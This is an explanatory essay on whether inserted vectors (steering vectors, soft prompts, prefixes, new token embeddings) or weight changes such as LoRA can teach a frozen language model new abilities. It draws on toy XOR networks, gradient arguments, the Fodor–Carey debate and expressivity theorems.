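# Inserting concepts into a frozen model or training new readers: which can teach a model something new?

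## Inserted vectors, readers and weight changes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its behavior depends on its input and on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in current models) set by training. Someone who wants a trained model to handle a new word, style or fact can change the weights, or they can freeze the model (leave every existing weight as it is) and insert a chosen vector, a list of numbers, into its input or internal state.

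Both routes are widely used, largely because retraining a whole model is expensive. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, count three routes because they treat changes to the input and changes to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) as separate kinds of adaptation. In both of these, the original weights process the new material, so the model may not be able to learn everything it could if its weights changed.

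### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. In the open model from *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the table covers 32,000 tokens and each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

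Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running total at each position, which is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream itself does no processing. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Whatever a layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

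The linear representation hypothesis is how people usually explain why a sum of vectors can carry meaning. It holds that many properties of a text, called features, correspond to directions in the space of activations. Sentiment and language are examples. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims that people often treat as one. The first, about writing, is that the activations are a sum of the features' representation vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The second, about reading, is that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activations (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) gives the feature's strength.

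A feature's representation vector and its probe need not be the same. Suppose, in a two-dimensional space, that "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 3 and happy at strength 2 produces the activation (5, 2). The probe (1, −1) returns 5 − 2 = 3, the correct value for cat. Happy doesn't affect this result because the probe's dot product with (1, 1) is zero. The probe (0, 1) returns 2 for happy. Accurate reading therefore requires each probe to be nearly at right angles to the *other* features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors may overlap with one another. Garg and colleagues also prove that a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once.

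*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Ostermann and colleagues rely only on a weaker version, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to succeed. That version is enough to explain how the methods below work.

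### Where a transformer reads

A reader is any set of weights that responds to a direction in the activations. A transformer has readers in three places.

Each layer starts with attention, which consists of several heads running in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream by a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much the first position takes from the second, and the value matrix determines what it takes. A further matrix then writes the result back into the stream. So the query and key weights respond to features that make one token relevant to another, and the value weights respond to features that are useful to carry from one to the other.

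The feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) write such a layer as FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V, leaving out constant terms. The layer takes the dot product of its input x with each row of K, called a key. The function f suppresses negative results, and the layer then adds up the rows of V, called values, weighting each by the result for its key. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students examine the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. For example, one key in the first layer was activated by passages ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer by passages about television shows.

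Newer models use a gated version of this layer, in which x is also multiplied by a second input matrix and the result scales each key's response. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested the key-value picture on gated models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They found feed-forward activations about as interpretable as the features that purpose-built analysis tools extract. On one measure, how well a few activations predict a property such as sentiment, the layer tested in the smaller Gemma 2 model scored 0.83 and the tool scored 0.85. But a transformer with random weights scored 0.80, so this measure alone is weak evidence that a key has learned anything, and the hand-labelled patterns are better evidence.

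The output layer is the last component to read the residual stream. It holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the stream's final state is the token's score. The higher the score, the more probable the token is as the next one.

### Four forms of insertion

Insertion means supplying a chosen vector to a model whose existing weights stay fixed. The common forms differ mainly in where the vector enters.

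A new token embedding enters the model at the bottom, in the table of word vectors. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add an invented word to the vocabulary, initialise its vector as a copy of an unrelated existing word's, and place the new word in ordinary requests such as "Give me a … answer". They pair each request with one response that shows the intended concept and one that does not, then train only the new vector until the model favours the first kind of response. Afterwards the word can go anywhere in a sentence. The model can take the word as input but cannot produce it, because the output layer covers only the original vocabulary.

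Soft prompts enter at the same level but in a fixed place. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) add a short series of trained vectors to the front of the embedded text. These vectors act like tokens that correspond to no word, and the frozen layers process them exactly as they process the rest of the input.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) also puts trained vectors, called a prefix, before the text, but it sets the activations of those extra positions at every layer instead of letting the model compute them from the layer below. In practice, the trained numbers are attention keys and values. They bypass the frozen key and value matrices, and the real tokens that follow attend to them through their queries. Li and Liang point out that this is more expressive than training the embedding layer alone.

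The user adds a steering vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, and the vector stays the same throughout generation. Often this needs no training. One method runs the model on a contrasting pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and uses the difference between the activations as the vector. Averaging such differences over many examples is more robust, but the effect still varies from input to input, and for some behaviours it is unreliable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces this unreliability to behaviours that no single direction approximates well.

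### Changing the weights

Full fine-tuning continues training a model on new examples and can change every weight. This produces a second model as large as the first, which becomes a burden when each task needs its own copy. Two families of methods avoid this by training a small number of additional weights.

Adapters are small networks placed inside the layers of a frozen model. The design in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) reduces the activations to a few dimensions, expands them again and adds the result to the original activations. The matrix that reduces the dimensions is a new reader, trained from scratch. According to the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023), adapters typically train 0.1 to 6 per cent as many parameters as the model contains.

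Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the architecture alone and adds a correction to existing matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, take a pretrained weight matrix W and replace it with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r, and A is r × k. The number r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. Only A and B receive training. Take an input x with k entries. Multiplying by A gives r numbers, one for each row of A, so each row is a trained reader that responds to one direction. Multiplying those r numbers by B gives a vector of d entries, which the layer adds, after scaling, to its usual output Wx. At rank 1 the correction responds to a single direction and writes along a single direction. At rank 8 it has eight of each.

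B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. After training, the user can permanently add BA to W, and the model then runs at its original speed. LoRA can in principle modify any weight matrix, but Hu and colleagues tested it only on the attention weights. If LoRA is applied to every matrix, then as r approaches the full rank of W, it can make nearly the same range of changes as full fine-tuning.

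### A sense of scale

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained both a new word and a LoRA correction on a version of Mistral 7B. The word had 4,096 trainable parameters, the width of the residual stream. LoRA on the query and value matrices had 425,984 per unit of rank, or 3,407,872 at the rank of 8 they used.

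LoRA trains r × (inputs + outputs) numbers per matrix, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. Mistral's query matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Its value matrix has 4,096 inputs but only 1,024 outputs, because groups of attention heads share their values. At rank 1, LoRA trains 8,192 + 5,120 = 13,312 numbers per layer, so the LoRA figure for 32 layers is 425,984. The other rows below follow from the model's dimensions in the same way, with typical or illustrative settings.

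| Method | Where it acts | Numbers in Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | Residual stream | 4,096 |
| New token embedding | Embedding matrix | 4,096 |
| Soft prompt, 5 vectors | Front of the input | 20,480 |
| Prefix, 10 positions | Attention keys and values, all layers | 655,360 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | Query and value matrices, all layers | 425,984 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Query and value matrices, all layers | 3,407,872 |
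| Adapters, two per layer, squeezing to 64 dimensions | New modules, all layers | about 34 million |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | about 7 billion |

Inserting vectors usually trains fewer parameters than changing the model's weights, but a ten-position prefix has more trained parameters than a rank-1 LoRA. Parameter count therefore can't fully explain any difference in what the two methods can teach.

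### Four kinds of novelty

"Something new" covers several things, and the evidence differs for each.

A new name is a label for something the learner already knows. If a family calls its television remote "the doofer", a guest can learn the name from one sentence because they have used remotes for years.

A new combination mixes things the learner knows separately. A baker who can make bread and curry can make a curry loaf the first time someone asks for one.

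New facts are associations the learner has never met and could not work out. For example, general knowledge about dogs doesn't reveal that the neighbours' dog, Biscuit, is six years old. Learning a name is different, although a name is also an association. The guest who has learned "doofer" can already answer any question about doofers, while someone who has learned only the name Biscuit still doesn't know how old the dog is.

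A new operation is a computation the learner does not yet perform. For example, someone who has never learned to read music may know a tune by heart but be unable to read it from a score. A new operation can be hard to distinguish from a combination of known ones. Long division consists of multiplications and subtractions that a child may already know. It counts as new if the child can't chain them together without further teaching.

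When an inserted vector or a trained adapter makes a model do something it did not do before, the model may already have had the ability, and the right prompt could have brought it out. Researchers call bringing out an existing ability elicitation, as opposed to teaching. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what the model could do beforehand.

One argument holds that the routes differ in which of the four kinds they can teach, because a frozen model can only recombine what its weights already read, and anything beyond that needs trained readers.

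## Why a frozen network can only use what it already reads, and what a weight change adds

The argument is short. Take a trained transformer, pick a layer, and write h for the residual stream at that point.

1. The layers after that point compute a fixed function of the stream. Call it f, so that the model's ordinary output is f(h).
2. Inserting a vector v changes what goes into f and leaves f itself alone. The output becomes f(h + v).
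3. Whatever v someone chooses, the result is therefore something that f already yields for some input.

Soft prompts, prefixes and new token embeddings supply extra vectors instead of shifting existing ones, but the same reasoning applies.

This conclusion is the weak form of the argument. It is nearly true by definition, because any behaviour an inserted vector v produces belongs to the family f(h + v), and by itself it rules out none of the four kinds of novelty. The strong form is the claim that insertion can only mix concepts the model already has. If so, a vector might produce a legal contract in rhyme, but never a computation the model does not yet perform. That would rule out both new operations and new facts.

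Transformers are not linear, so insertion can change how a layer treats h even though every weight stays the same. If f were linear, f(h + v) would equal f(h) + f(v), insertion would add the same fixed amount to the output scores for every text, and the strong form would follow. But a feed-forward unit with key k computes ReLU(k·h), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. After insertion, it computes ReLU(k·h + k·v). The constant k·v shifts the unit's threshold, so a unit that output zero on most texts may become active on them, and one that was often active may output zero. In Mistral 7B, one vector can't set every threshold independently, because each layer has 14,336 feed-forward units but the stream is only 4,096 numbers wide.

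Simple parts can also compose into very general computations. A computer's processor is a fixed arrangement of a few kinds of logic gate, and its programs enter as data. Everything the computer can do is built from combinations of AND, OR and NOT. Some neural networks are similarly general. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) proves that wide networks with fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function when training adjusts only the constant input to each unit. Whether a given language model is this general depends on its weights.

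### An example small enough to check by hand

For example, a network could have two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Two hidden units read them: p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a + b − 1). The output layer gives p a weight of 1 and q a weight of 0, so the network computes q but doesn't use it. The output is the number of inputs that are 1.

Suppose someone wants the network to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding constants to the inputs changes the output to ReLU(a + b + s) for some shift s. With s = −1 the network computes AND, which it did not do before. But no value of s gives XOR, because XOR rises and then falls as a + b goes from 0 to 1 to 2, and ReLU(a + b + s) never falls.

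Changing q's output weight to −2 solves the problem, because the output becomes p − 2q, which is XOR. The change to the output weights is (0, −2), a rank-one update. In LoRA's notation, B is −2 and A is (0, 1), a reader that reads q but not p.

Suppose the original network had one more frozen unit, r = ReLU(a + b + c − 2), with an output weight of −2, where c is a third input that is 0 in all ordinary data. When c = 0, the unit outputs 0 because a + b never exceeds 2, so no test on ordinary data could distinguish this network from the first one. Inserting c = 1 changes r to ReLU(a + b − 1). The output, p − 2r, is then XOR, with no change to the network's weights.

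| Setting | a + b = 0 | a + b = 1 | a + b = 2 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either network, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 2 | Count |
| First network, shift s = −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |
| First network, q's output weight set to −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | XOR |
| Second network, c = 0.5 inserted | 0 | 1 | 1 | OR |
| Second network, c = 1 inserted | 0 | 1 | 0 | XOR |

The weak form is consistent with this example, because the second network contained the circuit for XOR from the start. The example is evidence against the strong form, because the network only counts on ordinary data, and XOR is not a mixture of counts. A defender could reply that the network "had" the concept of XOR all along, but then the strong form means no more than the weak one.

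However, r exists only because the example required it. A real model may not contain the dormant circuit someone wants, even if it has billions of weights.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Language models do have a counterpart to c = 1, because insertion can put them into states that ordinary text never does. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this, assuming smooth activation functions and a model that started from random weights. Prompts are strings of tokens, so they can be listed, and each produces one set of activations. These form isolated points in a continuous space. A prompt can reproduce a steered activation only if that activation lands exactly on one of the points. The paper shows that the probability of this is zero, both for random vectors and for the usual kind, made by averaging over contrasting prompts.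 Even a vector designed to match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

So the family f(h + v) is wider than what prompting can reach. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a change of one billionth in a meaningless direction would also satisfy the theorem without visibly changing the output. Mishra and colleagues also claim that no prompt produces the steered *behaviour*, which doesn't follow, because different activations can lead to the same text.

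A prompt can sometimes achieve much of what a trained vector does. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It acted directly on the output layer, where it mainly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". When the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, the unmodified model gained 10 to 11 percentage points, about 75 per cent of the vector's gain.

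A vector one layer earlier did better and acted less like a prompt. Most of its effect passed through the last feed-forward layer, and it hardly changed which positions attended to which.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, have stronger evidence that useful vectors can put a model into an unusual internal state. They tested vectors for two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. If such a vector works by recreating the model's natural state for the task, transplanting that state into the same layer should work too. That transplant had less than 2 per cent of the effect of transplanting the natural states at that layer and every later one. The steering vectors achieved 54 per cent of that effect in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama, but only at 77 and 26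 times the length of the typical natural change. At natural length they did little. These are only two settings, which the researchers chose because steering worked well in them, but in both the vector did something other than recreate the model's natural state.

### The elicitation view

Many researchers who work with steering vectors believe that the vectors bring out abilities a model already has and do not teach new ones. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) coined the term "elicitation overhang" for abilities that a model has but nobody knows how to bring out. They imagine a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain circuits for eloquence and for mathematics, yet there may be no prompt that produces eloquent mathematics, because nothing in the training data was both. A vector might activate both circuits at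 once, which would be a new combination of existing abilities. Turner and colleagues doubt that the method could teach a new skill, but they did not test this.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) states the strong form as a "working assumption": a vector can amplify features the network already contains but cannot create new ones. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer on mathematics problems, again with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.6 to 73.8 per cent, against 78.9 per cent with full fine-tuning. They conclude that the reasoning skills were already in the model. But the result supports this only if one accepts the assumption, and the XOR example gives a reason not to. The starting score also exaggerates the change, since answers counted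 only in a particular format and the untrained model may often have failed to use it. The later finding about "To" is better evidence for elicitation because the model did not learn mathematics from that word, whether or not the assumption is true.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found that how much of a reasoning model's advantage can be recovered by adding vectors to its base model depends on how the reasoning model was trained. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models. For each pair, they trained 5 to 15 vectors, one for each type of reasoning step, and built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to pick a vector to add to the base model. The hybrids recovered about 76 per cent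 of the gap in mathematics scores when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning alone, but 11 per cent when it was trained by distillation, meaning on transcripts from a stronger model.

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The first claim is well supported, although a trained model, not the frozen one, determined when the hybrid used each mechanism. The second is less certain because a few vectors at one layer may be too coarse to reproduce distilled reasoning, and recovery improved with size, to between 15 and 20 per cent for the two largest distilled models.

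Facts may be harder to bring out than attitudes. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering vectors scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for an ordinary prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, the vectors scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for the prompt. The paper suggests that steering struggles to "inject" knowledge, but the model evidently holds much of that knowledge already, since it did well when prompted. The result therefore shows that such vectors are poor at retrieving known facts, and leaves open whether insertion can supply unknown ones.

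### What a weight change adds

An inserted vector v is the same for every text, whereas LoRA's correction is proportional to BAh and so varies with the text. Sinii and colleagues therefore suggest viewing LoRA as a set of "adaptive steering vectors". In their experiments, LoRA closed most of the gap between fixed vectors and full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 79.9 per cent with vectors, 85.4 with rank-4 LoRA and 86.5 with full fine-tuning.

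A vector can be added in any direction, but the model cannot respond to a direction that none of its existing weights read. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found what looks like a real case of unit q. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons an approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They gave the same reasoning transcripts to Llama-3.1-8B and to a distilled reasoning model made from it, and computed a vector in each from the activations shortly before the backtracking. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). Adding either vector reliably induced backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model.

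So the direction was already in the base model, and fine-tuning made later layers respond to it by backtracking. The direction is only part of the mechanism, however. It is also active in much text unrelated to backtracking, and Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model. Their test shows that the base model did not use this direction for backtracking. But they tried only these vectors in the base model, and some other v might still have produced the behaviour.

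Once training has built a reader, insertion can use it. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of that bit at layer 12 without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another. Comparable edits to other parts of the activations succeeded about 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to work on rather than a ready-made answer. This resembles inserting c = 1, except that fine-tuning had built the circuit.

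Some weight changes don't create a reader. *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that only strengthens or weakens existing connections, by multiplying them by trained factors. This would not help the first XOR network, because q's output weight is 0 and stays 0 when multiplied. If the weight had been −0.1, multiplying it by 20 would have been enough.

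Yao and colleagues prove that a rescaled matrix can write only within the space that the original matrix could already write to, whereas LoRA can go beyond it. For large matrices, this limit may rule out nothing, because a matrix without exact redundancies can already write in every direction. Xie and Alanwar (2026) also object in *The Intruder Threshold* that such arguments cannot distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning. In practice, rescaling and LoRA differ in which directions dominate. After training on eight domains in sequence, the overlap between the ten leading directions and the original ones was 0.91 under rescaling and 0.53 under LoRA, on a scale where 1 means no change. Even so, in a separate test on medical abstracts, rescaling reduced GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by up to 8.3 per cent, against 7.7 per cent for rank-1 LoRA. Much of domain adaptation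 may therefore need no new reader.

### The limits of gradient training

Weight training can add readers, but the training data restricts which ones. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive the restriction for a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Suppose the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is half the squared distance between Wx and a target y. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then

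(Wx − y)xᵀ = δxᵀ

where δ is the error. This is an outer product, a matrix in which every row is a multiple of x. The formula also holds inside deeper networks, as *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) likewise sets out, with x as the hidden state that enters the layer and δ as the error signal that comes back from later layers. For a vector v added to the layer's output, the gradient would be δ alone. The extra factor xᵀ is what ties a weight change to particular inputs.

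Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this matrix at each step. The total change is therefore a sum of outer products, and each of its rows is a weighted sum of hidden states from training. If a new hidden state is at right angles to all of them, the change doesn't affect how the layer responds to it. Saha and colleagues use this fact to prevent forgetting by keeping the updates for a new task at right angles to the directions that mattered for old tasks.

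The XOR network shows the restriction when we train only its two output weights, which start at (1, 0). The hidden state (p, q) is (1, 0) when one input is 1 and (2, 1) when both are. The change that gives XOR is (0, −2), which equals 4 × (1, 0) − 2 × (2, 1), so training on all cases can find it. If the training data contains only the case where both inputs are 1, every update is a multiple of (2, 1), and the weights end up at (0.2, −0.4). This gives the correct answer of 0 for that case, but reduces the output for a single 1 from the correct value of 1 to 0.2. And if c is 0 throughout the training data, any weight on c has a gradient of zero, so training never builds a reader for it.

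How much this restriction matters for a real model depends on the data. It should matter most when the training set is small and its examples are similar. A few thousand varied tokens could in principle cover all 4,096 dimensions of Mistral's residual stream, although many of them only faintly. The hidden states also change during training if earlier layers are learning too. With more varied data, the restriction is therefore a matter of degree, and new readers respond most to whatever was strongly active in training.

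Adam, the optimiser used in most fine-tuning, loosens the restriction further. It divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. Because it does this separately for each weight, the rows of the update no longer have to be mixtures of hidden states. In the example with only one training case, the two gradients always have a ratio of 2 to 1. Adam evens them out, so the weights move along (1, 1) and end up at about (0.33, −0.67). But a gradient that is always zero stays zero after the division, so c remains unread even with Adam.

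LoRA loosens this limit in another way, because its matrix A starts with random entries. Plain gradient descent adds mixtures of hidden states to the rows of A, but the random part remains. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) proves something similar for networks with two linear layers. If the first layer starts at zero, the combined weights stay within the span of the training inputs, and a nonzero start brings in other directions. A LoRA update can therefore respond to a direction that never occurred in training, but that response comes from the random start and not from anything the update learned about the direction.

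### Fodor's argument and Carey's reply

Philosophers and psychologists argued about the strong form decades before language models existed, but about children rather than networks. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that anyone can learn a language more expressive than one they already know. He concluded that "Not all the languages one knows are languages one has learned" (quoted in lecture notes from the University of Warwick). In his view, at least one language must be innate, and as powerful as any the person could ever learn.

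Fodor assumed that learning means forming hypotheses and testing them. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, explains how this assumption leads to a circle. To test a hypothesis about what "black" means, a child must be able to think it, which requires already having the concept of black. But nobody can learn a concept they already have, so hypothesis testing can't be a way of learning concepts. Deigan answers that a learner can arrive at a hypothesis by luck, through random sampling, without having been able to form it beforehand.

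The psychologist Susan Carey accepts that children start with rich innate concepts but denies that all later concepts are built out of them. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) argues that some later conceptual systems are radically discontinuous with earlier ones, and that a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping helps create the new resources. Number is a central example in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004). A child first learns to recite "one, two, three, four" as a list of placeholders, which have an order but little meaning. The child gradually connects the first few words with small collections of objects, and then notices that moving one word along the list means adding one object.

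Adults can learn in this order too. *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* gives the example of statistics students, who can learn that "alpha" and "the critical value" are inversely related before they understand either term. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but think bootstrapping is only one of several ways to do so.

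Fodor's argument does not carry over to weight training. A network can be trained on XOR without anyone first expressing XOR in terms the network already has. Error signals adjust the weights, which produces a reader for q. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) made a similar point, using a simple neural network to argue that more powerful structures can emerge by self-organisation, without anyone composing them from existing ones.

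The argument fits a frozen model better, because its set of operations is fixed. But a fixed set is a serious restriction only if the operations can't be combined into something general, the way logic gates can be. A new token embedding in a frozen model is roughly like one of Carey's placeholders, since it starts without a meaning of its own and acquires one from use. However, Carey's child ends up with new representational resources, whereas in the frozen model training can change only the new word's vector.

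## What theorems say about steering a frozen transformer through its input

Whether a frozen transformer's fixed operations combine into something general is partly a mathematical question. Theorems with different assumptions about the weights and the input give seemingly conflicting answers. Some limit what extra vectors in the input can do to an attention head, while others show that such vectors can make certain frozen transformers approximate almost any function.

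### How a prefix changes one attention head

For each position in a text, an attention head scores every position it can draw on. The softmax then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, if three content tokens have exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Now someone adds a prefix of one vector. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, observe that in the first layer this can't change the three scores, because the tokens and the frozen query and key matrices are the same as before. The prefix only adds a fourth term to the total. If that term is 10, the prefix takes half of the attention:

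| Position | Exponentiated score | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Token 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 20 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Prefix | 10 | none | 0.5 | 4 |

Every content weight has halved, and their ratio is still 6 to 3 to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values (single numbers here, vectors in a real model). It was 12 and is now 8, halfway between 12 and the prefix's value of 4. In general, if t is the old output, c is the prefix's value and λ is the share of attention that the prefix takes, the new output is

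t′ = (1 − λ)t + λc

A prefix can therefore pull the output towards c, but it can't make token 3 matter more than token 1. Fine-tuning can do this because it changes the query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores.

*Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) derives the same mixture for prefix-tuning, which trains the keys and values. Training them directly widens the choice of c but doesn't remove the restriction.

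With a longer prefix, c is a weighted average of several value vectors, and the weights depend on the query. A prefix of twelve vectors could therefore, in principle, pull different tokens in different directions. The trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined hardly did so, because each prefix position received nearly the same attention for every input. They suspect a conflict between a prefix vector's two roles, attracting attention and setting the direction of the pull.

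The share λ depends on the content, so the pull can be strong for some tokens and weak for others. Each head in a layer also has its own λ, so a prefix that takes nearly all the attention in one head and little in another changes the balance between heads, even though the ratios within each head stay fixed.

In the first version of their abstract, Petrov and colleagues called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. The revised abstract has "potentially less expressive", although "strictly" remains in the body of the paper. The weaker wording is correct. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers an attention head whose input is a single token. That token always gets a weight of 1, so the output is a fixed matrix times the input plus a constant, whatever the head's weights are. When a prefix is added, the token shares the attention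 weight with it, and for almost every prefix the output no longer has this form. No change to the head's own weights can reproduce that effect, so for a single head, prefixes and fine-tuning can each do something the other can't.

The same paper proves that no prefix leaves such a head's output unchanged, because a prefix always takes some attention. LoRA, by contrast, initially leaves the model exactly as it was.

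### What the next layer can and cannot do

A prefix in one layer does alter attention in the next, because it changes the vectors that the next layer compares. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. In the second layer, the score that position i gives to position j is tᵢ·Htⱼ, where H combines the frozen query and key matrices. If the first layer's prefix has turned each t into (1 − λ)t + λc, the score becomes a sum of four terms:

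- (1 − λᵢ)(1 − λⱼ) tᵢ·Htⱼ, the old score scaled down
- λᵢ(1 − λⱼ) c·Htⱼ, which depends on what is at position j
- (1 − λᵢ)λⱼ tᵢ·Hc, which depends on what is at position i
- λᵢλⱼ c·Hc, which depends on the content only through the shares

The term with c·Htⱼ can reorder attention. Suppose two tokens had scores of 2 and 1, and every λ is 0.5. Scaling reduces the scores to 0.5 and 0.25. If c·Htⱼ is 0 for the first token and 4 for the second, the scores become 0.5 and 1.25, and the second token now receives more attention than the first. (The last two terms are the same for both tokens and cancel in the softmax.)

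A prefix can't give a frozen model a new rule for pairing tokens. Fine-tuning can, because it replaces H with H + ΔH, which adds tᵢ·ΔHtⱼ, a term that can depend on the two tokens' contents together in any way. For example, a prefix might make every token attend more to dates, but it can't make each person's name attend to that person's date of birth unless H already pairs them.

This limit is not quite strict. Petrov and colleagues describe the terms with c·Htⱼ and tᵢ·Hc as each depending on only one position. But λⱼ depends on the content at position j, so λⱼ multiplied by tᵢ·Hc involves both positions, though only through a single number from each. Feed-forward layers add further possibilities. They therefore judge, without proving it, that the expressiveness of prefixes in deep models is "likely" still very limited, and they support this with experiments on small models that sort and count.

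### Frozen transformers that take programs as input

In the same paper, however, Petrov and colleagues design a transformer in which a single soft-prompt vector controls the answer to every possible one-token input. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the vector has V entries, and entry i encodes the answer to token i. Attention combines the vector with the user's token, and the feed-forward layers pick out the matching entry. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign an answer to each input. One soft-prompt vector can select any of the 27, whereas one ordinary prompt token can select at most 3 of them.

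This construction is a lookup table, so whoever writes the vector must already know every answer. It is consistent with the derivation above because the attention pattern never has to change.

A real model also produces a somewhat wider range of outputs when prompted with vectors instead of tokens. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively, though this is still far from arbitrary control over the output.

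Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head with suitable frozen weights can approximate any continuous function when given the right prefix, though the prefix may have to be very long. In their survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) add that for functions from sequences to sequences, the required depth grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. They also warn that such a guarantee doesn't imply that training can find the prefix.

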